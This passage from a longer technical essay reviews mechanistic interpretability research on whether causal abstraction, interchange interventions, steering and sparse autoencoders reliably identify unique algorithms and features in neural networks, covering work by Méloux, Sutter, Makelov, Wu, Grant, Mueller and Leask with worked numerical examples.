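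In another XOR network among these examples, four of the 56 formulas passed. One amounts to "at least one input is 1, and not both are", and another to "it is not the case that both are 1 or neither is". These state the same condition in different words, and their mappings use the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 swapped. The other two formulas are also rewordings of each other and differ from the first pair only by checking twice that at least one input is 1, so the four formulas describe two algorithms.

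The disagreement about location is more serious. Even the simplest formula had two perfect mappings, which put "at least one input is 1" in different neurons. A researcher who found only one mapping could edit the neuron it identified without knowing about the other mapping.

Some readings conflict because the search allowed only variables with two values. One neuron on the list can be read as either a NAND gate (1 unless both inputs are 1) or a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0), depending on where the boundary between the two values is set.

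| Inputs | Neuron's activation | Boundary at −0.003 (NAND) | Boundary at 0.321 (NOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One 0, one 1 | Between −0.003 and 0.321 | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron's activation falls into three ranges, depending on whether zero, one or two inputs are 1. NAND treats zero and one alike, while NOR treats one and two alike. A researcher who allowed a variable with three values could describe the neuron without choosing between the two gates. The definition of a feature therefore affects how many explanations a researcher finds.

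Other readings differ only about states that never occur naturally. Suppose two neurons in the first hidden layer compute NAND and NOR. One reading in the list says that a neuron in the next layer is 1 if either of them is 1, and another says that it copies the NAND neuron. These readings agree on every input, because NOR is never 1 when NAND is 0. They disagree only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which would require both inputs to be 1 and both to be 0. But a researcher could create this state by patching in the two neurons' values from different runs, and so decide between the readings.

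The totals therefore overstate the number of rival mechanisms in some ways, but they also understate it because the circuit-first search ignored gates spread over several neurons. Even without the rewordings, more than one explanation passes, which is enough to weaken the realists' argument from success. If one of the two pairs of formulas is right, 2 of the 54 wrong formulas passed, or about 4 per cent. That is close to the rate in the earlier example, where most of the candidates that passed were wrong.

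Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists also accept rival descriptions. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but predict the same results. A pragmatist can likewise accept rival descriptions of a neural network.

### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks that each computed one logic gate, and varied the number of neurons in each hidden layer from two to five. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search, and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one minimal mapping. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds, because they tested only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network.

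The more gates a network learned to compute at once, the fewer explanations it had, probably because it had fewer spare parts. This trend was statistically significant up to four gates. Other changes to training made less difference or had mixed effects. Noise in the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the average number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

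It is hard to predict from this what would happen in a language model, which has many more neurons than these networks but also learns many more tasks. As a partial check, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in the MNIST dataset. They searched only its final layers, which have 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons, and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. The problem therefore remains with realistic data. But the part they searched is about as small as the XOR network, so the result is little evidence about the effect of size.

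### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Méloux and colleagues looked for variables only in neurons and groups of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activation. They proved that for any algorithm that solves a task, and any network that performs it, some map gives a perfect score on every swap between real runs. The theorem has five assumptions:

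1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out.
2. Every input produces a different activation in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some activation of that layer makes the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
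5. The network gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.

The first assumption holds for text and digital images. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, ignoring computer rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all or nearly all tokens in their vocabulary.

An example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a network adds a, b and c, and one layer has a different activation for every input. One researcher thinks this layer represents a + b, and another thinks it represents b + c. As before, each swaps the value of their variable from the source (4, 5, 10) into the base (1, 2, 3), so the first researcher predicts an output of 12 and the second predicts 16.

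Both can be right if each uses a suitable map. For example, the map could translate each activation into a code with two entries, both equal to the input's number on a numbered list of inputs. If the base is input 7 and the source is input 20, their codes are (7, 7) and (20, 20). The first entry is supposed to hold the algorithm's variable, and because it identifies the input, anyone with the list can use it to look up either a + b or b + c.

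Swapping the first entry gives the code (20, 7). No input has this code, so nothing yet determines which activation it should stand for. By the third assumption, some activations make the network answer 12 and others make it answer 16. The first researcher's map translates (20, 7) into an activation that produces 12, and the second researcher's into one that produces 16. Each can do this for every pair of inputs, because the proof guarantees enough unused activations for all the mixed codes. Both researchers then have an IIA of 100 per cent, but only because they built their predictions into their maps.

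This would not be possible with the two-neuron adder from earlier sections, because it violates the second assumption. The adder keeps only a + b and c, so it produces the same activation for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3). With (4, 5, 10) as the source, the b + c hypothesis predicts 16 for the first base and 17 for the second. No map can give both answers, because the two bases have the same activation. When a network discards information, interventions can therefore rule out some algorithms even if the map is unrestricted.

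### Perfect scores on untrained models

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity and measured IIA on pairs they had not used in training. The simplest maps left the neurons as they were, the next allowed only linear changes of axes, as in distributed alignment search, and the most complex were reversible neural networks.

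They began with the earlier task of judging whether two pairs both match or both differ. In a trained three-layer network, linear maps scored much lower in the third layer than in the first two. This would normally suggest that the network represents the two comparisons early and then combines them. But non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer. The most complex map also scored more than 80 per cent on an untrained network with random weights.

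However, not every algorithm passed. The hypothesis that the network copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step scored about 50 per cent with all three types of map, which is no better than guessing if half the answers are "true". Further tests suggested that the activations contained the information but the non-linear map was not powerful enough to use it.

In the second task, indirect object identification, a model given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published versions from many stages of training.

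With a non-linear map, Sutter and colleagues achieved perfect or nearly perfect IIA on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size from 31 million to 410 million weights. The two smallest models never learn the task, and their fully trained versions scored lower than their random ones. The researchers suggest that these models' activations become too similar late in training for the map to extract the necessary information.

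The results for the largest model over the course of training are more useful. The model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. With an eight-layer non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect throughout, even before training began, so that score was not evidence that the model had learned the algorithm. With one- and two-layer non-linear maps, IIA became perfect only later in training. With a linear map, it rose roughly in line with the model's performance and was nearly perfect only at the end.

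### Putnam's stone

Philosophers had already met a similar problem when asking what it takes for a physical system to run a program. On the simplest account, a system runs a program if some translation maps the system's successive states onto the program's. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that, on this account, almost any object runs almost any program. John Searle made a related argument in 1992.

Suppose a stone warms over four minutes and passes through states 1, 2, 3 and 4. A program for a traffic light goes through red, green, red and green. If we call states 1 and 3 "red" and states 2 and 4 "green", the stone has run the program.

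David Chalmers replied that a system runs a program only if its physical parts correspond to the parts of the program's state and affect one another in the corresponding ways. The correspondence must also hold for changes that could have happened but didn't. For example, the traffic light might have a button that keeps it red, but nothing in the stone corresponds to the button or would have kept the stone "red".

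Interchange interventions test what would happen if a variable had a different value, which seems to meet Chalmers's demand, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that such tests are not enough if the map is unrestricted. The map determines which physical change counts as setting b + c to 15, so a researcher can choose a change that produces the predicted answer. Sofia made the same mistake in the dialogue by Jørgensen and colleagues when she rejected every action that did not fit her prediction.

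Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, show that an ordinary map can also be doubtful. One circuit checks whether each of two pairs matches and then compares the results. A second circuit checks only the first pair and computes the final answer directly from all four items. It has no variable for whether the second pair matches, but that can be worked out from the first pair's result and the final answer. A reversible translation therefore turns the second circuit into the first. But to set "the first pair matches" to false under this translation, a researcher has to overwrite one variable in the second circuit and give another a new rule. Geiger and colleagues ask whether anyone would want to say that the second circuit implements the first circuit's algorithm.

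They conclude that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps, and that the right class depends on what the explanation is for. Some philosophers would allow only operations on states that represent something. By the criteria Geiger and colleagues adopt, a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. The last condition is a reason not to fit an algorithm too closely. If a network treats one mismatched pair as a match, an algorithm with that exception built in predicts the network perfectly, but under that algorithm the network has made no mistake. We can say that the network misrepresents the pair only if we prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well.

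### Restricting the map

The easiest way to avoid the theorem is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. This makes it possible for the test to fail, as it did for the largest Pythia model before it learned the task.

But this reply requires at least a partial definition of "feature", because the class of maps allowed determines which parts of an activation can hold a variable. A feature is a neuron or group of neurons if the map must leave neurons as they are, and a direction or subspace if the map may rotate the axes. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps to researchers who have reason to think the features they are looking for are linear. They also point out that it is hard to learn how networks encode information from a method that assumes the answer.

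Some evidence supports the linear assumption. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers have found such representations in small networks trained on artificial tasks. But most searches in language models looked only for linear representations and could easily have missed non-linear ones. Linear maps can also contribute to the result themselves, since they sometimes gave a higher IIA than the model's accuracy on the task.

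Restricting the map between an explanation and a network does not guarantee that only one explanation will fit. Méloux and colleagues allowed maps only to neurons and groups of neurons, a stricter rule than allowing rotations, and still found thousands of perfect mappings in some networks with five neurons per layer. Restricting maps helps to show that a network has learned something, but may leave several accounts of what it has learned.

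### Testing on new inputs

Another reply is to require that the map work on inputs nobody used to find it. The maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof list what to do with each pair of inputs, so they provide no rule for a new input. In one experiment on indirect object identification, IIA was low on test sentences that contained none of the names used for training. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be central to such tests, and Geiger and colleagues also recommend studying implementation in connection with generalisation and prediction.

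This reply does not require a definition of "feature", since the same test applies to neurons, directions and non-linear maps, but researchers must decide which inputs count as new. The near-perfect scores on random Pythia models also came from held-out examples, but the names in those examples were not kept separate from the names used in training. A researcher who held out only sentences would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who held out names. The choice depends on the claim being tested. To test whether the model tracks who is giving, whatever their name, researchers need new names.

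Testing whether explanations generalise cannot always distinguish between them. XOR has only four possible inputs, so the only new inputs to test are those four with small amounts of noise added. Two algorithms can also give the same result for every swap, old and new. A researcher can then combine several changes at once, as in the example of the NAND and NOR neurons, but the algorithms may give the same result for every combination too.

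### Preferring simple maps

If a complex map and a simple one score equally well, it seems reasonable to prefer the simple one. The lists in the proof are complex because they need an entry for every ordered pair of different inputs, which means 999,000 entries for 1,000 inputs. A rotation of a layer with 100 neurons has 4,950 adjustable numbers, however many inputs there are.

It is hard to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Researchers had the same debate about probes. Besides the test on random labels, they proposed reporting accuracy at several levels of complexity and counting the bits needed to describe a probe together with its errors. Sutter and colleagues think none of these proposals settled the debate, and they see no principled way to settle it for alignment maps. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity also failed to single out one explanation in their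 networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

Preferring simple maps does not require a definition of "feature", but it can introduce one implicitly. If we describe a layer by its neurons, a rotation counts as simple because it has few parameters. Someone who described the same layer in curved coordinates might find a different map simpler.

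It is easier to compare how well the same type of map scores on a trained network and on a random one. This requires neither a definition of "feature" nor an agreed measure of simplicity. For the largest Pythia model, the comparison supports the linear map but not the eight-layer map, which scored equally well before training. However, a higher score after training shows only that training made the algorithm easier to find in the network, and a rival algorithm might show the same improvement.

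### Comparing networks without naming an algorithm

Even if many explanations fit one network, researchers may be able to tell whether two networks work the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They try to detect whether two networks have equivalent explanations without first finding an explanation of either.

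Their method creates variants of each network by changing components that do not contribute to the behaviour, which should leave the explanation the same. It then measures how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. If two networks share an explanation, each should be no closer to its own variants than to the other network. Each of n rounds makes two such comparisons, one starting from each network, and s is the number in which a network is at least as close to its own variant. The score is

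$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

With ten rounds there are 20 comparisons. If a network is closer to its own variant in ten of them, the score is 1, and the method cannot tell the two networks apart. If this happens in 19, the score is 0.1.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four that sort the list and two that count, built a transformer for each, and generated 100 variants of each transformer. Scores were high for networks with the same algorithm. They averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Without any information about what the networks did, the method therefore detected that two sorting algorithms have more in common than a sorting and a counting algorithm.

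Sun and Toneva then applied the method to indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Earlier circuit studies had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit and the Pythia models another. The average scores were consistent with this, at 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights counted as equivalent, so they suggest that researchers could study the smaller model and apply the explanation to the larger one.

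The experiment with the six algorithms is better evidence than the work on language models, because the researchers knew the right answer. For the language models, they used the earlier circuit studies both to decide which components to change and to check the scores. If several circuits can explain the same behaviour, a different choice of circuit might have produced different variants and different scores.

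Sun and Toneva do not need a list of features, but they must still choose a class of alignment maps. They acknowledge that if any map is allowed, every circuit can count as implementing every explanation, which makes the comparison trivial. Their similarity measure is also linear, so it could miss what two networks share if the networks encode it non-linearly.

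## Whether an intervention changes only what it is said to change

An intervention can produce the output a researcher predicted, but by a route the network does not normally use. Woodward's conditions for a proper intervention rule out some of these cases by requiring researchers to change the supposed cause without disturbing the outcome's other causes. Philosophers call an intervention that breaks this rule "fat-handed". For example, if a drug lowers blood pressure and also thins the blood, a drop in strokes does not show which change prevented them. This problem differs from the ambiguity of "lowering total cholesterol", because even an exactly specified intervention can be fat-handed.

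### A direction with two unrelated parts

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how swapping part of an activation can go wrong in this way. A swap along a direction changes the output only if the two inputs have different projections onto the direction and later parts of the network respond to changes along it. But these two properties can come from different components of the direction. One component may be causally disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but doesn't affect anything later in the network. The other may be dormant, meaning it could affect the output but hardly varies on normal inputs.

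A simplified version of their example has a layer with two neurons. The input x also reaches the output by a path that bypasses the layer:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad \text{output} = x + 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2$$

The first neuron is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant, so the layer contributes nothing and the output is always x. An input of 1 produces the activation (1, 0), and an input of 5 produces (5, 0). Suppose a researcher takes 1 as the base and 5 as the source, and swaps along the diagonal direction d = (0.71, 0.71). The projections are 0.71 and 3.54, so the swap adds 2.83d, or (2, 2), which changes the base activation to (3, 2). The output is then 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, as if the diagonal held the value of x.

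Swapping only the first neuron gives (5, 0), as does swapping the whole layer, and swapping only the second neuron leaves (1, 0). The output is 1 in all three cases. The diagonal swap works only because it uses a difference in the first neuron to give the second a value it never normally has.

### Tests on GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small using indirect object identification, a task in which a prompt mentions Mary and John, then John again as the giver, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. Wang and colleagues (2023) had described a circuit for this task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads, called name movers, use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it.

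Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction in this MLP's activations that could be swapped to transfer the position signal from one sentence to another. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on later layers. They could therefore remove the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions and repeat the swap. They also searched for a direction in the residual stream after layer 8. Every part of the residual stream there can affect some later computation, so they instead removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect which name three name movers copy.

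The table shows how much each swap reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means the wrong name was ahead on average, as the researchers intended. The test sentences used different names, objects and templates from those in the search.

| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in the lead | Runs in which the model chose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
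| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal in the example. Swapping along it removed almost half the lead, but swapping the whole MLP activation slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared when its disconnected part was removed. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction does not show that the MLP has learned anything about the task.

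They expect the problem to be common. If two components communicate through the residual stream, any MLP between them also receives the signal, so its neurons will probably vary with it, even if only in dimensions that don't affect later layers. The MLP can also write almost any vector into the residual stream, including one that imitates the signal. A search for a direction to intervene on can therefore combine a direction that varies with the signal and one that produces the imitation.

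The same pattern appeared when Makelov and colleagues made GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". It also helps explain a finding by Hase and colleagues (2023) about ROME, a method that replaces a fact by editing one of an MLP's weight matrices. They found that ROME edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 closely resemble interventions along a single direction. Without the disconnected part, those interventions scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means that the model is certain of the new answer. A successful edit to a layer therefore does not show that the layer stores the fact.

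### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that genuine representations usually vary in some directions that later layers ignore, because nothing requires a network to avoid this. On this view, a large disconnected part is an ordinary fact about the network's geometry.

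Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the original version of the example, in which a third neuron inside the layer plays the role of the path around it. The activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The third neuron carries x, yet its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). When they use only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject a direction that both sides consider genuine.

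This result depends on scaling. The remainder has a length of 0.45, while Makelov and colleagues define a swap using a direction of length one. With the remainder rescaled to length one, the output is 5 and the third neuron passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but here it makes it smaller. Rescaling still does not make the test reliable in this network, because the diagonal also passes. The output responds only to changes along (0, 2, 1), and swapping along that direction always copies the source's answer. The diagonal does fail the test in the two-neuron version, where x bypasses the layer, as the residual stream bypasses an MLP.

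Wu and colleagues also repeated the experiment on GPT-2 and got similar scores, about 4 per cent in the MLP and 70 per cent in the residual stream. They interpret 4 per cent as a failure to find anything, not as a misleading success. They add that the lead can shrink a lot without changing the answer. It halves, for example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's average lead on this task corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1, and halving it would reduce them to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

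The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Each search used a single pair of facts, so it could find a direction that simply makes the model return the source's answer. Such a direction might not work for any other fact.

Both sides accept the main measurements but disagree about how to describe them. One could say that the two-neuron layer contains two copies of x that cancel out, since swapping along (0.71, 0.71) adds 4 to the output and swapping along (0.71, −0.71) subtracts 4. On this description, the first swap changes only one of two real causes. If the neurons are the real units, the same swap is fat-handed, because it changes the dormant neuron as well as the one that holds x.

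Makelov and colleagues accept that the mathematics allows both descriptions. They think cancelling copies are unlikely, because almost every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain them. Their argument also relies on the boundaries between attention heads and MLPs, and they acknowledge that "illusory" would be harder to defend if researchers could redraw those boundaries freely. The disagreement therefore depends partly on which units are real. Geiger is also an author of the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

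### Activations that no input produces

A swap can also create an unnatural activation even when every number in it is normal by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of natural activations that fill a disc. If the disc has a radius of 1, taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. They prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes lined up with the axes avoid this problem when researchers swap individual neurons.

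Grant and colleagues also tested three methods on language models with seven or eight billion weights. They added the difference between two average activations, replaced activations with SAE reconstructions, and made swaps with a version of DAS. With all three methods, the altered activations differed more from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations did.

This doesn't undermine a claim about the output if the difference doesn't affect later layers. It matters more when the altered activation switches on a neuron that is normally inactive. In one of their examples, a network distinguishes class A from class B. The activations for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Subtracting the average for B from the average for A gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

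A neuron in the next layer computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

This neuron's value is zero for all four natural activations. Adding the steering vector to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the neuron's value to 0.5 and makes the network answer "A". The two neurons that normally identify A stay at zero. Adding the same vector to the second B activation also makes the network answer "A", but it does so by activating one of those two neurons.

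Such changes can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a context signal to the network. Normally, a signal below 1 cannot make the network choose C. After steering, a signal above 0.75 was enough. A researcher who tested only signals below 0.75 would not notice the difference.

An intervention can have high interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) and still produce activations that differ from natural ones. Grant and colleagues ran an experiment with artificial activations, in which two numbers determined which of ten classes an activation belonged to and 16 others were noise. Ordinary distributed alignment search (DAS) reached an IIA of 99.7 per cent, with a distance of 0.032 between altered and natural activations on a standard measure. A version that kept each altered activation close to the average of natural ones with the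 intended values reached 99.9 per cent and reduced the distance to 0.007.

They also tested whether an alignment found on one group of classes worked on another. Across 30 searches, the distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. But these searches used only three training methods, which may have differed in other ways that affected accuracy.

An intervention that activates a silent neuron need not be fat-handed. The neuron lies on the path from the altered activation to the output, so Woodward's conditions allow it to change. The experiment correctly measures the altered activation's effect, but natural activations may have a different effect.

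### Steering one concept and moving others

Steering provides the clearest cases of fat-handed intervention. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,459 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, such as news or science. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B activations for these sentences. The SAEs separated the concepts well by correlational measures. Most dictionary entries predicted only one concept, although the best prediction of a concept generally required about ten entries.

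Mueller and colleagues then chose the entry most strongly correlated with each label, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. They used probes on the model's final layer to measure how the labels changed. To score selectivity, they divided the size of the intended change by the total size of the changes in other concepts' labels.

When the labels were only weakly correlated in the training data, average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. A score of 0.25 means the unintended changes added up to four times the intended one. They were spread over seven to nine other labels, so each was about half as large as the intended change on average. Some individual scores were much higher than average. Sparse shift autoencoders, which provably recover the right concepts under certain conditions, scored only 0.29 in Pythia and 0.37 in Gemma.

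When the researchers steered with two features at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, and this additive prediction explained 98 to 100 per cent of the variance. But features can have additive effects without being selective. Suppose one feature raises sentiment by 2 and tense by 1, while another raises sentiment by 1 and tense by 2. Using both raises sentiment and tense by 3 each, as addition predicts, even though neither feature changes only one concept.

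These figures may exaggerate the problem for gentler interventions, since five times the highest training value is probably outside the normal range. The choice of entries may also have contributed. Arad and colleagues (2025), cited by Mueller and colleagues, found that the entries that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output. The experiment still shows that intervening on a feature that predicts one concept can change several. For the "blissful" vector, a higher preference score does not show whether steering also changed other behavior, such as how the model followed instructions.

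### Backup components

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant if others compensate for its absence. Wang and colleagues found "backup name movers" in GPT-2, heads that act somewhat like the main name movers. McGrath and colleagues (2023) later showed that normally dormant components can become active when researchers remove an earlier one.

Suppose one head contributes 3 points to the right name's lead, and a backup head contributes 2 points only when the first head is missing. Removing the first head then lowers the lead by only 1 point. The ablation is not fat-handed, because it affects the backup only by removing the first head. It correctly measures the overall effect of losing the head but underestimates the head's normal contribution.

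Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour stops without it. Swapping tests whether the component is sufficient, meaning that putting it in the right state produces the behaviour in a run where the behaviour would not otherwise occur. If either of two heads can supply the right name, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. Each is necessary but not sufficient if the model needs both.

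Wu and colleagues found that several heads in layer 8 of GPT-2 together carry the signal about the position of the repeated name. Swaps based on the combined output of the layer's attention heads had an IIA of about 48 per cent. No single head scored above 0 per cent, and the two most important heads together scored below 20 per cent. A researcher who tested only one head at a time might wrongly conclude that none carried it.

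Neither test shows how the network normally works. In the two-neuron example, the diagonal is sufficient to change the answer, although the layer normally contributes nothing. Removing a component can also push later activations outside their normal range, which can make the component seem necessary even if the network hasn't lost information it needed.

### Controls

Researchers can check for each of these problems, and most of the checks do not require an agreed definition of "feature".

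| Control | What it can reveal | Does it need a definition of "feature"? |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole component as well as the direction | An effect that depends on a dormant direction | No, but it treats the component as a meaningful unit |
| Remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore | An effect that depends on a disconnected part | No |
| Repeat the search with random weights | A search that succeeds even in an untrained component | No |
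| Compare altered activations with natural ones | Activations outside the normal range | No |
| Look for neurons that become active only after the intervention | Pathways the network does not normally use | No |
| Repeat the intervention in other contexts | Effects that the original prompts did not show | No |
| Measure changes in other concepts | Side effects of steering | Not a general one, but it needs a list of separate concepts |
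| Ablate groups of components, or hold later ones at their normal values | Backups that hide a contribution | No |

Some of these controls can only reduce the risk. Grant and colleagues point out that nobody can test every context, and that keeping activations close to natural ones does not guarantee that inactive neurons stay inactive. The whole-component swap can also give a false alarm if a layer really contains two representations that cancel each other out.

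Checking for side effects is the hardest check to do without agreeing on what the units are. If steering with the "blissful" vector also makes Claude calmer, a researcher who thinks bliss and calm are separate concepts would call the intervention fat-handed, meaning that it changes more than its target, while one who thinks calm is part of bliss would expect Claude to become calmer.

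## Whether the same features turn up again

Whether steering towards bliss also changes something else depends on what the network's units are. Researchers can look for evidence of real units without first agreeing on a definition of "feature". If a network contains such units, independent searches should find the same ones, whereas units produced by the search should change with its settings. Most of this research uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so in this section "feature" means an entry in an SAE's dictionary unless otherwise stated.

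### When two entries count as the same

Researchers usually compare two entries by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In many studies, two entries count as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7.

A match at a cosine similarity of 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance. Activations in GPT-2 Small have 768 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large usually have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. But directions with a similarity of 0.7 are still 46 degrees apart, so there may be real differences between them.

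The bleggs and rubes show how much the threshold can matter. Suppose one dictionary has entries for blue (1, 0), red (−1, 0), egg (0, 1) and cube (0, −1), and another has an entry for each of the four objects. The blegg entry, (0.71, 0.71), has a similarity of about 0.707 to both "blue" and "egg". At a threshold of 0.7, every entry in each dictionary has a match in the other, so a researcher would report perfect agreement, but at 0.75 no entry has a match.

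Matching rules also vary in strictness. Each entry has an encoder direction, which helps determine when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses two rules. The loose rule requires only a decoder similarity above 0.7, while the strict rule also requires an encoder similarity above 0.7 and requires both directions to match the same partner. An entry with a decoder similarity of 0.9 and an encoder similarity of 0.6 passes only the loose rule.

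### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of units that cannot be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and inserted entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. If an added entry makes the smaller SAE's reconstructions more accurate, it supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it makes them less accurate, the smaller dictionary already covered that information and the SAE now adds it twice.

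Entries tended to improve the reconstruction if their best match had a similarity below 0.7 and to worsen it if the similarity was higher. This gave Leask and colleagues a practical reason to choose that threshold. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary (43 per cent) had no counterpart in the dictionary half its size. Lin and Liu describe the missing share as about a third, which is too low for this pair.

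One of the entries missing from the smaller dictionary was for the phrase "make sure". The nearest entries there had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 0.77 higher than the larger one's on inputs where this entry was active, and 0.48 higher elsewhere. Inserting all the unmatched entries reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10 per cent.

In Gemma 2 2B, the change from helpful to redundant entries came at a similarity of about 0.4, so Leask and colleagues used that threshold instead of 0.7, which would have counted many redundant entries as new. The same similarity score may therefore mean different things in different networks.

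Larger dictionaries also show feature splitting, where several entries divide up what one entry covers in a smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite an example from Bricken and colleagues (2023), who found an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into separate entries for letters, digits and encoded text. A realist can accept this kind of splitting, since a broad category and a narrower one within it can both be real, as mammals and bats are.

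Realists have a harder time explaining why entries also combine. Some entries in the larger dictionaries resembled several entries in a smaller one, as the blegg entry resembles both "blue" and "egg". A larger dictionary has room for more of these combinations, and the sparsity penalty favours them even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 dictionary entries instead of on activations. The second SAE represented each entry as a sum of about four parts. The parts of an "Albert Einstein" entry included science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing.

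These results show that many entries can be split into smaller units. Those smaller units may not be the network's own, because the second SAE was also trained to favour sparse descriptions, and it explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether the network has units of its own, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

### Dictionaries trained from different random seeds

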